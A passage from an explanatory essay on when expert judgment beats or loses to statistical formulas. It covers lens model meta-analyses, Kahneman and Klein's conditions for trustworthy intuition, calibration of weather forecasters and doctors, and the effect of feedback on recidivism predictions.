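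| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as models built to copy the judges, so the judges seem to have contributed little more than whether each cue should raise or lower the forecast. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) found that random weights, applied consistently, predicted more accurately than hiring experts across three datasets covering 847 people.

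The weights in a formula matter less than one would expect. If two unrelated cues, X and Y, are measured on the same scale, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double produce predictions that correlate 0.80, even though their relative weights differ by a factor of four. If the cues themselves correlate 0.5, as test scores and school grades might, the predictions correlate 0.93. Getting the direction of a cue wrong does far more damage. With unrelated cues, the predictions of X + Y and X − Y do not correlate at all.

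The same tolerance helps linear formulas predict well even when the true relationship isn't linear. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Adding the three measurements still gave a correlation of 0.97 with those values, because a higher measurement always meant a higher value.

Equal weights can even predict better than weights fitted to past outcomes. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which is the estimation variance that Shmueli describes, while equal weights involve no estimation. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* cites a 2010 proof by Davis-Stober and colleagues that equal weighting has less of this variance than ordinary fitting. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases per cue to do better on new cases. Equal weights did better in the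 grades studies, which had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue, but fitted weights did much better in Goldberg's study, which had 78 patients per cue.

Even there, choosing the right scales and signs was enough to get nearly all the accuracy of the best weights. A formula from Goldberg's earlier work, which added three of the eleven scales and subtracted two others, scored 0.44.

### How much does inconsistency explain?

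*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the largest collection of lens model studies, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers (the 2008 journal version counts 249). On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcome. Formulas that applied each person's own weights consistently would have reached 0.64, and the best linear formulas reached 0.79. On these figures, imperfect weights reduced accuracy more than inconsistency did.

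That comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the best formula was often scored on the same cases used to fit its weights. In the Illinois grades study, the best formula's correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.57 when it was applied to new students. Bad weights therefore reduce judges' accuracy by less than the comparison suggests.

Karelaia and Hogarth also compared experts with novices:

| | Experts (27 tasks) | Novices (200 tasks) |
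|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Predictability of the outcome (Re) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Match of weights (G) | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Knowledge the formula misses (C) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of a copy | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The difference in accuracy between novices and experts was not statistically significant, and the two groups mostly faced different tasks, so it doesn't show that novices judge better. Many of the novices were in laboratory experiments with two or three cues, where the right weights are easier to match. After allowing for how predictable the tasks were and how much the linear formulas missed, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices. But their weights were no closer to the right ones, and the experts were no more accurate overall.

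A formula that copied the experts would have been hardly more accurate than they were, even though they were inconsistent. Putting their averages into the lens equation suggests that inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about 0.09 and that knowledge outside the formula raised it by about 0.06. These estimates are rough, because an average of products is not the product of averages. But they count against the claim in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) that only the part of a judgment that a linear formula can reproduce is related to outcomes. That claim seems close to true of novices but too strong for experts.

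A later review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), reached a similar result with 52 tasks from 35 studies. It used tasks chosen to resemble real decisions and left out any in which judges received feedback. The copies were at least as accurate as the judges in about four fifths of the tasks, with an average advantage of 0.07. The advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, but the uncertainty range for experts was −0.07 to 0.10, so the true figure could be zero. In one study, two experts and two students all forecast temperature and rain, and copying them brought no gain on any of the four tasks, probably because they were already very consistent.

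These averages may be too low because of measurement error. If a hospital records some diagnoses wrongly, even a perfect forecaster will disagree with the records. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, therefore corrected 31 studies for such errors, and for other distortions such as splitting a continuous outcome into two categories. In their account, unreliable judgments and unreliable outcome records both pull G down:

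observed G = true G × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the outcome)

If both reliabilities are 0.8, a true G of 0.9 will appear as 0.72. The full correction also adjusts for studies that cover an unusually narrow or wide range of cases. With these corrections, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate the copies' average advantage at 0.23 instead of 0.07, though the 0.23 comes from a subset of the studies.

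There are three reasons to prefer the smaller number. For the ten medical tasks in that subset, the corrections raised the advantage from 0.01 to 0.35, so nearly all of it depends on them. Correcting for the judge's full unreliability may also remove the same error twice, because G compares two fitted formulas, and fitting a formula to many judgments already averages out much of the judge's random error. Finally, a clinic that adopts a copy has to use it with imperfect measurements.

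### Inconsistency and neglect of base rates

Inconsistency is a different fault from ignoring the base rate, which is how common an outcome is. An inconsistent doctor might give identical patients a 20% chance of having a disease on Monday and 40% on Friday. A doctor who ignores the base rate might say 40% every time, although only one such patient in ten has the disease. A formula copied from the second doctor would also give 40%.

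The lens equation cannot detect this fault, because a constant error does not change a correlation. Goldberg points out that, for the same reason, clinicians' differing assumptions about how common psychosis was could not have affected the results. The copies in that study must have outperformed the clinicians by being more consistent.

This also means lens model studies probably understate what a specialist could gain from a formula when the task is to give a probability. A formula fitted to outcomes takes the base rate from the data, which a formula fitted to the specialist's judgments cannot do. Dawes, Faust and Meehl add that formulas don't use many of the mental shortcuts people do, such as judging a case by its resemblance to a typical example, which is a common reason people overlook the base rate.

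Base rates do affect the correlation when they differ between groups of cases. Suppose one clinic sees a much higher proportion of psychotic patients than another. A psychologist who ignores which clinic a patient came from leaves out a useful cue, which lowers G.

### What experts supply

A formula can only weigh the cues that someone has chosen and recorded. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and recording cues but bad at combining them. He compares the skill of choosing cues to chess, where grandmasters consider no more moves than other strong players but know which ones to look at.

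The clearest case is Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, rated nine features of each slide and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the nine features modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but had not combined it well. The formula's weights had to be fitted to the patients' survival. Fitting them to the overall severity ratings would not have helped, because making those ratings more consistent would not have made them predictive.

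Experts also know whether a higher value of a cue predicts a better or worse outcome, and how to record the cue so that this holds across its whole range. Body temperature is a poor cue for a linear formula because very high and very low readings are both bad signs. A doctor can fix this by recording how far the temperature is from normal.

Small choices of this kind can decide whether a formula beats the experts. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, and formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. Dawes calls this the one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. But several of the ratios had a few extreme values that distorted the fit. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers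 they were modeled on. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly. Picking the best of five ratios after seeing the results overstates its accuracy a little, but the loan officers had asked for these ratios themselves.

Specialists may do better when they look for cues themselves. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, among tasks with more than three cues, people's accuracy averaged 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues and 0.46 when researchers gave them the values. Across all tasks, C was also higher when people found their own cues (0.13 versus 0.03), which suggests they were using information the researchers had left out of the formula.

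A formula can include this kind of information too. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggest that clinicians record whatever else they think matters, even their overall like or dislike of the person, and add it to the formula as another cue. After enough cases, the clinic can check whether the new cue predicts anything and weight it accordingly.

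## When does experience produce reliable intuition?

Some professionals rely on cues they cannot name, so no formula includes them. A nurse in neonatal intensive care may feel that a baby is falling ill before any test shows it. Army interviewers and stockbrokers have equally strong feelings about recruits and shares, but those feelings turn out to predict very little. Psychologists who studied people like the nurse came to admire expert intuition, while those who studied people like the interviewers came to distrust it. In 2009 Gary Klein, a leading member of the first group, and Daniel Kahneman, a leading member of the second, jointly described when intuition deserves trust.

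### What experts recognise

The admirers of expert intuition call their field *naturalistic decision making* because they mostly study professionals at work. The tradition goes back to Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. Masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves less purposefully. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a chess board and asked them to recall it. Larrick and Feiler report that masters remembered positions from real games better than novices did, but were no better at remembering pieces placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters had stored perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, along with good responses to them.

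For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about their most challenging incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. Commanders compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of them, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action for it, nearly always within a minute.

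Klein and his colleagues called this *recognition-primed decision making*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The commander matches the scene to a type of fire they know, using cues such as the colour of the smoke.
2. Having recognised the type, they know what should happen next and which action is typical.
3. If there is time, they imagine carrying out that action.
4. If it seems to work, they do it. If it doesn't, they adjust it or go on to the next most typical action.

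In one incident, the commander took less than a minute to decide how to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign. He thought of the standard rescue harness, imagined his crew turning her over to attach it, and saw that this would put everyone in danger. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which his crew could buckle onto her from behind, and told them to use it.

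Recognition can also warn a commander that something is wrong. One firefighter led his men into a burning house and found that water had little effect on the flames at the back. The house was also very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not match the pattern of a normal house fire.

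These stories show how commanders decide, but not how often they are right. Klein and colleagues say they were studying the decision process, not whether the decisions were correct, and they found errors of judgment in some incidents. One error was using the ladder belt, which was made for a firefighter in a thick coat. The woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. The interviews also relied on memory, and the researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that a commander had supposedly passed over.

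The evidence about nurses has a similar gap. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. The researchers asked them about particular babies and drew out a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, which then went into a training programme. But stories of babies whom nurses rightly worried about can't be used to calculate the nurses' accuracy, because they leave out false alarms and missed infections.

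*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes why it is hard to assess newborns in intensive care. A bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the newborns who get it may begin with signs that look like those of an immature digestive system. Each sign means little alone, but several together suggest trouble. If so, a nurse may know something that a simple sum of the cues would miss. But psychologists believed the same about the personality questionnaire in Goldberg's study, where a sum usually did better than they did.

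Nurses also fail to act on signs that are much easier to read. *Clinical Judgment Lit Review Executive Summary*, from NCSBN, the body that represents US nursing regulators, cites a study that found 60% of cardiac arrests among hospital inpatients were preventable. In nearly half of those cases, staff had recorded signs of decline in the previous 24 hours but had not acted on them. These were basic signs such as heart rate and breathing rate. A ward may therefore fail to respond to obvious signs even if some nurses are skilled at reading subtle ones.

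### The illusion of validity

Kahneman's doubts began in the Israeli army in 1955, where he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how they would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He believed the statistics, but he remained just as confident when he judged individual candidates. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

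In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky began their research on *heuristics and biases*, the study of errors people make when they rely on mental shortcuts. They first asked sophisticated statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, how many people various experiments would need. The statisticians' intuitive answers broke rules they certainly knew. Kahneman and Tversky recommended that researchers calculate sample sizes instead of guessing them.

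Kahneman and Klein give an example of how a shortcut can produce a bad forecast. People are told that Julie, who is about to graduate from university, could read fluently at age four, and they have to guess her average grade. Most answer an easier question, how remarkable it is to read at four, and immediately think of an equally impressive grade. If the correlation between early reading and university grades is 0.3, and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, the best guess for her grades is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average.

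Julie's grade comes to mind as quickly and easily as the ladder belt did. The two traditions were studying different kinds of intuition. One kind comes from long experience of a task and the other from a general shortcut, and the person having the intuition can't tell which it is.

### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Kahneman and Klein start from Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. A nurse recognises that a baby is sick in much the same way as anyone recognises that a friend is tired.

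If intuition is recognition, it needs cues to recognise. Kahneman and Klein's first condition is therefore that the environment has high *validity*, meaning stable relationships between later events and cues that could in principle be identified, even if the expert can't name them. For example, a building about to collapse very probably gives early signs, but public information about a share probably doesn't indicate its future price.

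The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which requires long practice and feedback that is quick and clear. One of Klein's commanders, at a fire in a plastics factory, knew that if his hoses were reaching the base of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, and he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. In effect he had made a forecast and learned within a minute that it was wrong. A firefighter may get dozens of lessons like this in one night, while an interviewer who selects officers may wait years for a single result, if it ever arrives. (In what psychologists call *wicked* environments, the feedback itself is misleading.)

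The amount of practice needed varies. A child needs far fewer than a thousand examples to learn to tell dogs from cats. Larrick and Feiler report that reaching the top in chess, music or medicine typically takes about 10,000 hours, although some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000. Researchers got the 10,000-hour figure by counting the hours of people who had succeeded, so it may be a poor guide to what an average person would need. Easy practice stops helping after a while, so a doctor who sees only simple cases will stop improving at diagnosis.

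Kahneman and Klein treat both conditions as necessary. They also argue that if an environment offers valid cues and good feedback, people with enough talent will eventually develop skilled intuition.

### Luck and confidence

An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game because good bets reliably improve a player's chances, even though the player will lose many of them. If a player learns to pick hands that win 60% of the time, there is still more than a one-in-three chance of winning five or fewer out of ten, and the player might wrongly conclude that the method is useless. Over 400 hands, the player would almost never win 200 or fewer. Chance slows learning, but someone can still learn by playing thousands of hands under the same rules, whereas a person who makes one similarly uncertain judgment a year would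 need decades to find out whether they were any good at it.

People can also mistake luck for skill. If many investors buy shares at random, a few will do well for several years in a row and understandably believe they are talented. Kahneman and Klein call the financial industry a rich source of examples.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, which is different from how good it is. Three references from a job applicant's friends may agree perfectly and make an employer very sure, even though the employer learns little more from three than from one. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people feel confident when they can construct a simple and coherent story, whether or not it has any basis in reality. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time.

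Klein is more hopeful about some professions. He finds that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to make judgments outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes. He also argues that real experts are good at noticing when a case is abnormal, as the firefighter did in the hot, quiet house. But Kahneman and Klein agree that noticing something odd about a fire is different from noticing something wrong with one's own judgment, and even experts seem to be bad at noticing their own errors.

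### Where formulas should gain most

Based on their conditions for reliable intuition, Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to clearly outperform experts in two situations. The first is when validity is very low. People then have trouble finding the weak cues and using them consistently, while a statistician can find them in a large set of records. If validity is zero, however, a formula can do no better than a person. The second is when validity is very high, as with automatic trains at airports. People are already nearly perfect at such tasks, but their attention occasionally lapses.

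On this view, the many cases Meehl and Grove recorded in which formulas outpredicted people mostly show what happens when people work with weak cues. Kahneman and Klein argue that the studies contain no clear case in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. They say people learn efficiently and will find a simple, valid cue if they get enough experience and quick feedback.

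Libby's study of bankruptcy fits this argument poorly, although it tested bankers rather than clinicians. A single financial ratio predicted failure better than the loan officers who were given it, so the officers did not make full use of a simple, strong cue. Kahneman and Klein could reply that lenders wait years to see whether a firm fails, so the officers lacked quick feedback.

Whether experts beat a formula is also a separate question from whether they beat novices. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* proposes that experts' advantage over novices is greatest on moderately structured problems. Presumably novices can also solve very well-structured problems, and even experts have little information to work with on very unstructured ones. In the paper's main experiment, which used a moderately unstructured problem, experts chose fewer but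 more informative pieces of evidence than novices did, and their judgments were more accurate and agreed more closely with each other. If both ideas are right, specialists are most worth consulting on problems between these extremes, where they know much more than an outsider and a formula has less to add.

### Shanteau's professions

Kahneman and Klein built on Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992), which observed that the two research traditions had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers mostly tested experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly. Cognitive scientists found excellent performance, but they mostly tested experts on problems that don't change, such as those in physics. Shanteau argued that competence depends on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, thinking skills and decision strategies,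 and on whether the task is suitable.

He found evidence of good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. The table lists the features he thought separated good performance from bad.

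| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
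| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| problems divide into parts | problems do not divide into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

The lists are an imperfect guide to forecasting. Many of the successful professions involve judging something that already exists, such as the quality of this year's wheat, while most of the unsuccessful ones involve predicting what people will do. The lists may therefore partly separate easy questions about the present from hard questions about the future. The standard of comparison may also have differed, since researchers often tested psychologists against formulas and chess masters against weaker players.

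Some of the features may also result from expertise. A field whose members understand their subject will tend to agree about what they see and develop useful instruments, so agreement and decision aids can't fully explain why its members do well. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018), a later review, attributes low competence in some fields to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback, and a lack of accurate tools. The review also points out that people can have an expert's knowledge and speed without an expert's results, so fast, fluent judgment doesn't show that someone has met Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

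### Experts at part of the job

The three professions on both of Shanteau's lists led Kahneman and Klein to the idea of *fractionated expertise*, which means being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not at others. They believe this is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking "hard" data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at judging "soft" signs of fraud. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* also cites a 1991 review by Bédard in which expert auditors' assessments differed more from each other than those of less experienced auditors.

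Kahneman and Klein's other example is financial analysts, who are skilled at judging companies but not at spotting underpriced shares. Analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which builds their confidence, but feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. Their confidence can then carry over to tasks they have not mastered, and their clients will find it just as hard as they do to tell which tasks those are.

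Kahneman applies the idea to people who use their knowledge for a new purpose, like an analyst who moves from valuing companies to picking shares, while Klein applies it to people who do their usual job in an unfamiliar situation, like weather forecasters predicting hail, which they do less well than predicting temperature and rain.

One of the fires in Klein's data, at an oil pumping station, burned for about a week, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. The commanders relied on recognition for only 10 of their 22 decisions, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They held group discussions and eventually brought in consultants. They had noticed that the fire was beyond their experience, which supports Klein's view that experts can recognise a novel problem. But the novelty of an oil depot fire is unusually obvious, and an analyst who goes from judging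 a company's prospects to predicting its share price gets no such warning.

An experiment suggests that even a small change to a familiar task can undermine expertise. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a problem with the same logic as a task they were good at, but without its familiar context. The experts performed far worse. Green and colleagues conclude that they had learned rules of thumb that worked in one setting, with little grasp of the underlying concepts. A specialist's record on one type of forecasting question is therefore weak evidence of how well they will do on another, even if both seem to require the same knowledge.

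### Is the argument circular?

Kahneman and Klein treat experts' failure as evidence that an environment has low validity. Discussing Tetlock's finding that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers, they write that the experts' consistent failure "suggests that the problem is in the environment". But if experts' failure is how we know that an environment has low validity, then low validity can't also explain why they failed. The experts could also have failed because valid cues existed and nobody had learned them.

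In a separate argument, Kahneman and Klein ask how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have predicted the result. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about the next century, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts about the next year. Some people consistently outpredicted others in the intelligence tournament, which suggests that short-term political questions have some valid cues.

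For share prices, they avoid this circularity by reasoning from how markets work instead of from traders' results. Validity can also be measured. Karelaia and Hogarth use the lens model's *Re*, the accuracy of the best linear formula, to show how predictable an environment is. Researchers can calculate it from cues and outcomes, without using expert judgments.

Kaufmann and colleagues report the numbers needed to compare fields in this way. Some of the judges were students.

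| Field | Predictability (Re) | Judges' accuracy | Match of weights (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Business | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Psychology | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Other | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Outcomes in psychology were about as predictable as outcomes in medicine, but the judges were only about half as accurate, mainly because the weights they gave the cues were much further from the right ones. Among the experts in psychology, G was just 0.17, even though Re was 0.80. Low validity can't explain this result. The psychologists seem to have had valid cues but not learned how to use them, which is a failure of the second condition. Better records or a formula could help those psychologists, but neither would help someone in an environment with no valid cues.

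The table also gives little support to the idea that validity alone determines how much a formula outperforms judges. The best formula outperformed the judges by 0.21 in business and 0.46 in psychology, although the two fields were about equally predictable. This is only a partial test, because none of the fields had very low validity on average.

These figures are rough. The figure for psychology experts comes from only four tasks, the tasks differed between fields, and researchers often calculate Re from the same cases they used to fit the formula, which makes it too high. Re can also be too low, because it covers only recorded cues. Before Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed the nurses, a formula built from the published signs of infection would have missed some of the cues the nurses used. A formula that predicts new cases well therefore shows that valid cues exist, but they may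 also exist when a formula fails.

Re also measures only part of what Kahneman and Klein mean by validity, because it captures how strong relationships are but not how stable they are. Suppose half of a poker player's hands win 60% of the time and the other half win 40% of the time. The correlation between the type of hand and the result is only 0.2, far lower than anything in the table. Yet poker counts as a high-validity game because the odds never change. To measure validity in their sense, a researcher would also need to check stability, for example by fitting a formula to one decade and testing it on the next.

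The second condition also makes the theory too easy to defend. Kahneman and Klein say that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet often ignored important facts about players and paid too much attention to their looks. If the cues were valid and the feedback was good, this counts against the claim that skill will eventually develop. A defender could answer that the feedback was poor, because scouts wait years to see how a young player turns out. Someone could make a similar excuse for almost any failure. In a fair test, researchers would rate the cue validity and feedback of many tasks before looking at how well the experts did.

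### Forecasts that people reason out

Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgments that come to mind in seconds. Many forecasts take days, during which the forecaster may read reports, look up base rates and build a model. The first condition still applies, because analysis can't help if no information available today is related to the outcome. But careful work can find cues that intuition would miss, so useful forecasts may be possible in an environment too irregular for good intuition.

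The second condition, personal practice, applies less strictly to deliberate reasoning, which can also draw on theory and other people's cases. An astronomer can use the laws of motion to predict an eclipse without the long practice a chess player needs to develop intuition. The statisticians in Kahneman and Tversky's study had poor intuitions about sample sizes, but they could have calculated the right answers. A lack of personal practice is therefore a serious objection to a specialist's hunch, but a weaker one to a forecast based on a tested model.

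Kahneman and Klein disagree about whether to delay intuition when there is time to think. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman advised delaying it until all the information is in, because an early number tends to pull later estimates towards it. Klein worried that this could suppress valuable insights. They also disagree about when checklists are useful. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks such as preparing a plane for take-off, but thinks ambiguous situations call for expertise. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most when validity is low, since a list of questions about where each number came from may prevent overconfidence.

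Problems in business strategy are often close to unique. Klein said executives' intuitions about them are still worth hearing, while Kahneman said he would trust those intuitions less than Klein does. When there is time, both would check a gut feeling before acting on it.

Even a deliberate forecast usually contains some intuition. An epidemiologist can use theory and records to work out how a new virus might spread, but must still decide whether the evidence justifies a probability of 60% or 80%. That decision depends on a sense of how often similar reasoning has been right before, which the epidemiologist can learn only by making forecasts and finding out what happened.

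## Does fast feedback make forecasters accurate?

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who learned to forecast from feedback. They predict rain every day for years and see within a day whether it fell. Larrick and Feiler report that when US forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that forecasters could also give reliable probabilities for maximum and minimum temperatures.

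Physicians are the standard contrast to weather forecasters. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead 2009, first published in 1981) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' chances of having pneumonia. The usual explanation is that doctors lack the prompt, clear feedback that weather forecasters get.

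The doctors' probabilities were too high overall, which is a fault of calibration, but they recognised which symptoms were more informative, both when present and when absent, and they seemed to use the base rate correctly. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, an analysis of US National Weather Service rain forecasts, found the forecasts well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. So the famous contrast between doctors and weather forecasters shows that the forecasters are better calibrated, but not that they discriminate better.

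The two jobs also differ in several ways besides feedback. Weather forecasters publish a probability every day, while doctors mostly decide whether to order an X-ray. Missing a case of pneumonia may kill a patient, and an unnecessary X-ray does little harm, so a doctor has a reason to overestimate the probability of pneumonia. Rain is also common in most places, while few people with a cough have pneumonia. And forecasters often start from a computer's or a colleague's estimate. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports an experiment on how such guidance affects forecasters' rain probabilities.

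Doctors also get some feedback. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians ordered X-rays more often for patients they thought were more likely to have pneumonia. A doctor who overestimates the risk should therefore see many clear X-rays, which is the evidence needed to correct the mistake. If doctors still overestimate the risk, a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation.

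### How many cases does it take to learn a cue?

Speed matters less than the number of cases a person sees and how strongly the cue is related to the outcome. Suppose someone keeps perfect records and wants to know whether a cue is any use. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship, and accept a 5% risk of being fooled by a worthless cue. If the cue's correlation with the outcome is r, they need roughly this many cases:

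cases = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A correlation of 0.6 has a z of 0.69 and takes about 20 cases to detect, while a correlation of 0.2 has a z of 0.20 and takes about 194.

| Correlation of cue with outcome | Cases needed | At one a day | At one a week | At one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 3 weeks | 5 months | 20 years |
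| 0.4 | 47 | 7 weeks | 11 months | 47 years |
| 0.2 | 194 | 6 months | 4 years | 194 years |
| 0.1 | 783 | 2 years | 15 years | 783 years |

A weather forecaster can learn to use a weak cue in months, but someone who forecasts one election a year would need two centuries. No political cue is likely to keep predicting the same outcome for that long.

Real learners need more cases than this, because they rely on memory and watch many cues at once. If someone tests ten unrelated and worthless cues at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look useful.

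Large calibration errors are much easier to detect than small ones. Suppose a doctor gives five patients an 80% chance of pneumonia and only one turns out to have it. If 80% were right, a result that bad would happen less than 1% of the time, so five cases are enough to show that something is wrong. By contrast, it takes about 140 cases to show that events someone rates at 80% really happen 70% of the time. This suggests that forecasters who get feedback will correct gross overconfidence quickly but learn weak cues slowly, if at all.

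### Experiments with immediate outcomes

*Expertise* by Collins describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which immediate feedback taught people very little. Seventy-two MBA students played 20 rounds of a game about buying a company. In the standard version, the company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any bid that matches or exceeds it. If a student bids $60, the owner sells only when the company is worth $60 or less, so it is worth $30 on average to the owner and $45 to the student, who loses an average of $15 on each purchase. Every other positive bid also loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. Only five of the 72 students worked this out.

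Collins presents this as a case where expertise failed to develop even though the conditions for it were in place. That seems too harsh on the students. Someone who bid $60 every time would buy about 12 companies in 20 rounds and make money on about four of them. Results vary so much that an average loss of $15 over 12 purchases is only about two standard errors from zero, so even a student who kept careful records could barely be sure the strategy was bad. The students could have found the answer by reasoning, but 20 noisy outcomes gave them little evidence for it.

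Noisy outcomes can even make people's forecasts less consistent. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* describes experiments in which people forecast inflation from the real records of 20 unnamed countries and saw the true figure after each forecast. The feedback reduced their over-forecasting and overconfidence, and these gains lasted after it stopped. However, it had no clear effect on their overall error, because it also made their forecasts more erratic. In one experiment, the extra random error completely cancelled out the benefit. Presumably people treated each surprise as informative when much of it was chance. More feedback brought no further improvement, which makes sense if they had learned about their own bias but little about inflation.

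### Predicting who will reoffend

The best test of feedback began as a study of whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, was any better than ordinary people at predicting reoffending. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, covering sex, age, current charge and previous offences. On average, participants were right 62% of the time about who would be arrested again within two years, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A formula that used two cues did about as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

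However, Dressel and Farid told participants after every answer whether they had been right, and judges don't get such feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 645 people in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), and chose at random who would get feedback. They also added three sets of cases in which reoffending was rarer. In one set, participants predicted whether the same defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, and only 11% of the defendants were. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. For people who got feedback, it counts only their last ten answers, after they had had a chance to learn.

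| | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | Violent arrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62 | 60 |
| People with feedback | 64 | 83 |
| COMPAS | 65 | 89 |
| Formula fitted by Lin and colleagues | 68 | 89 |
| Predicting "no arrest" every time | 52 | 89 |

Feedback hardly improved accuracy when about half the defendants were arrested again, but it improved it greatly when few were. The researchers told everyone the base rate and repeated it throughout, yet people without feedback still predicted far too many violent arrests and got 40 of every 100 answers wrong. At most 11 of those errors could have been arrests they failed to predict, so at least 29 were false alarms. People who got feedback learned how rare arrests were by seeing one "no" after another, and they began to predict fewer.

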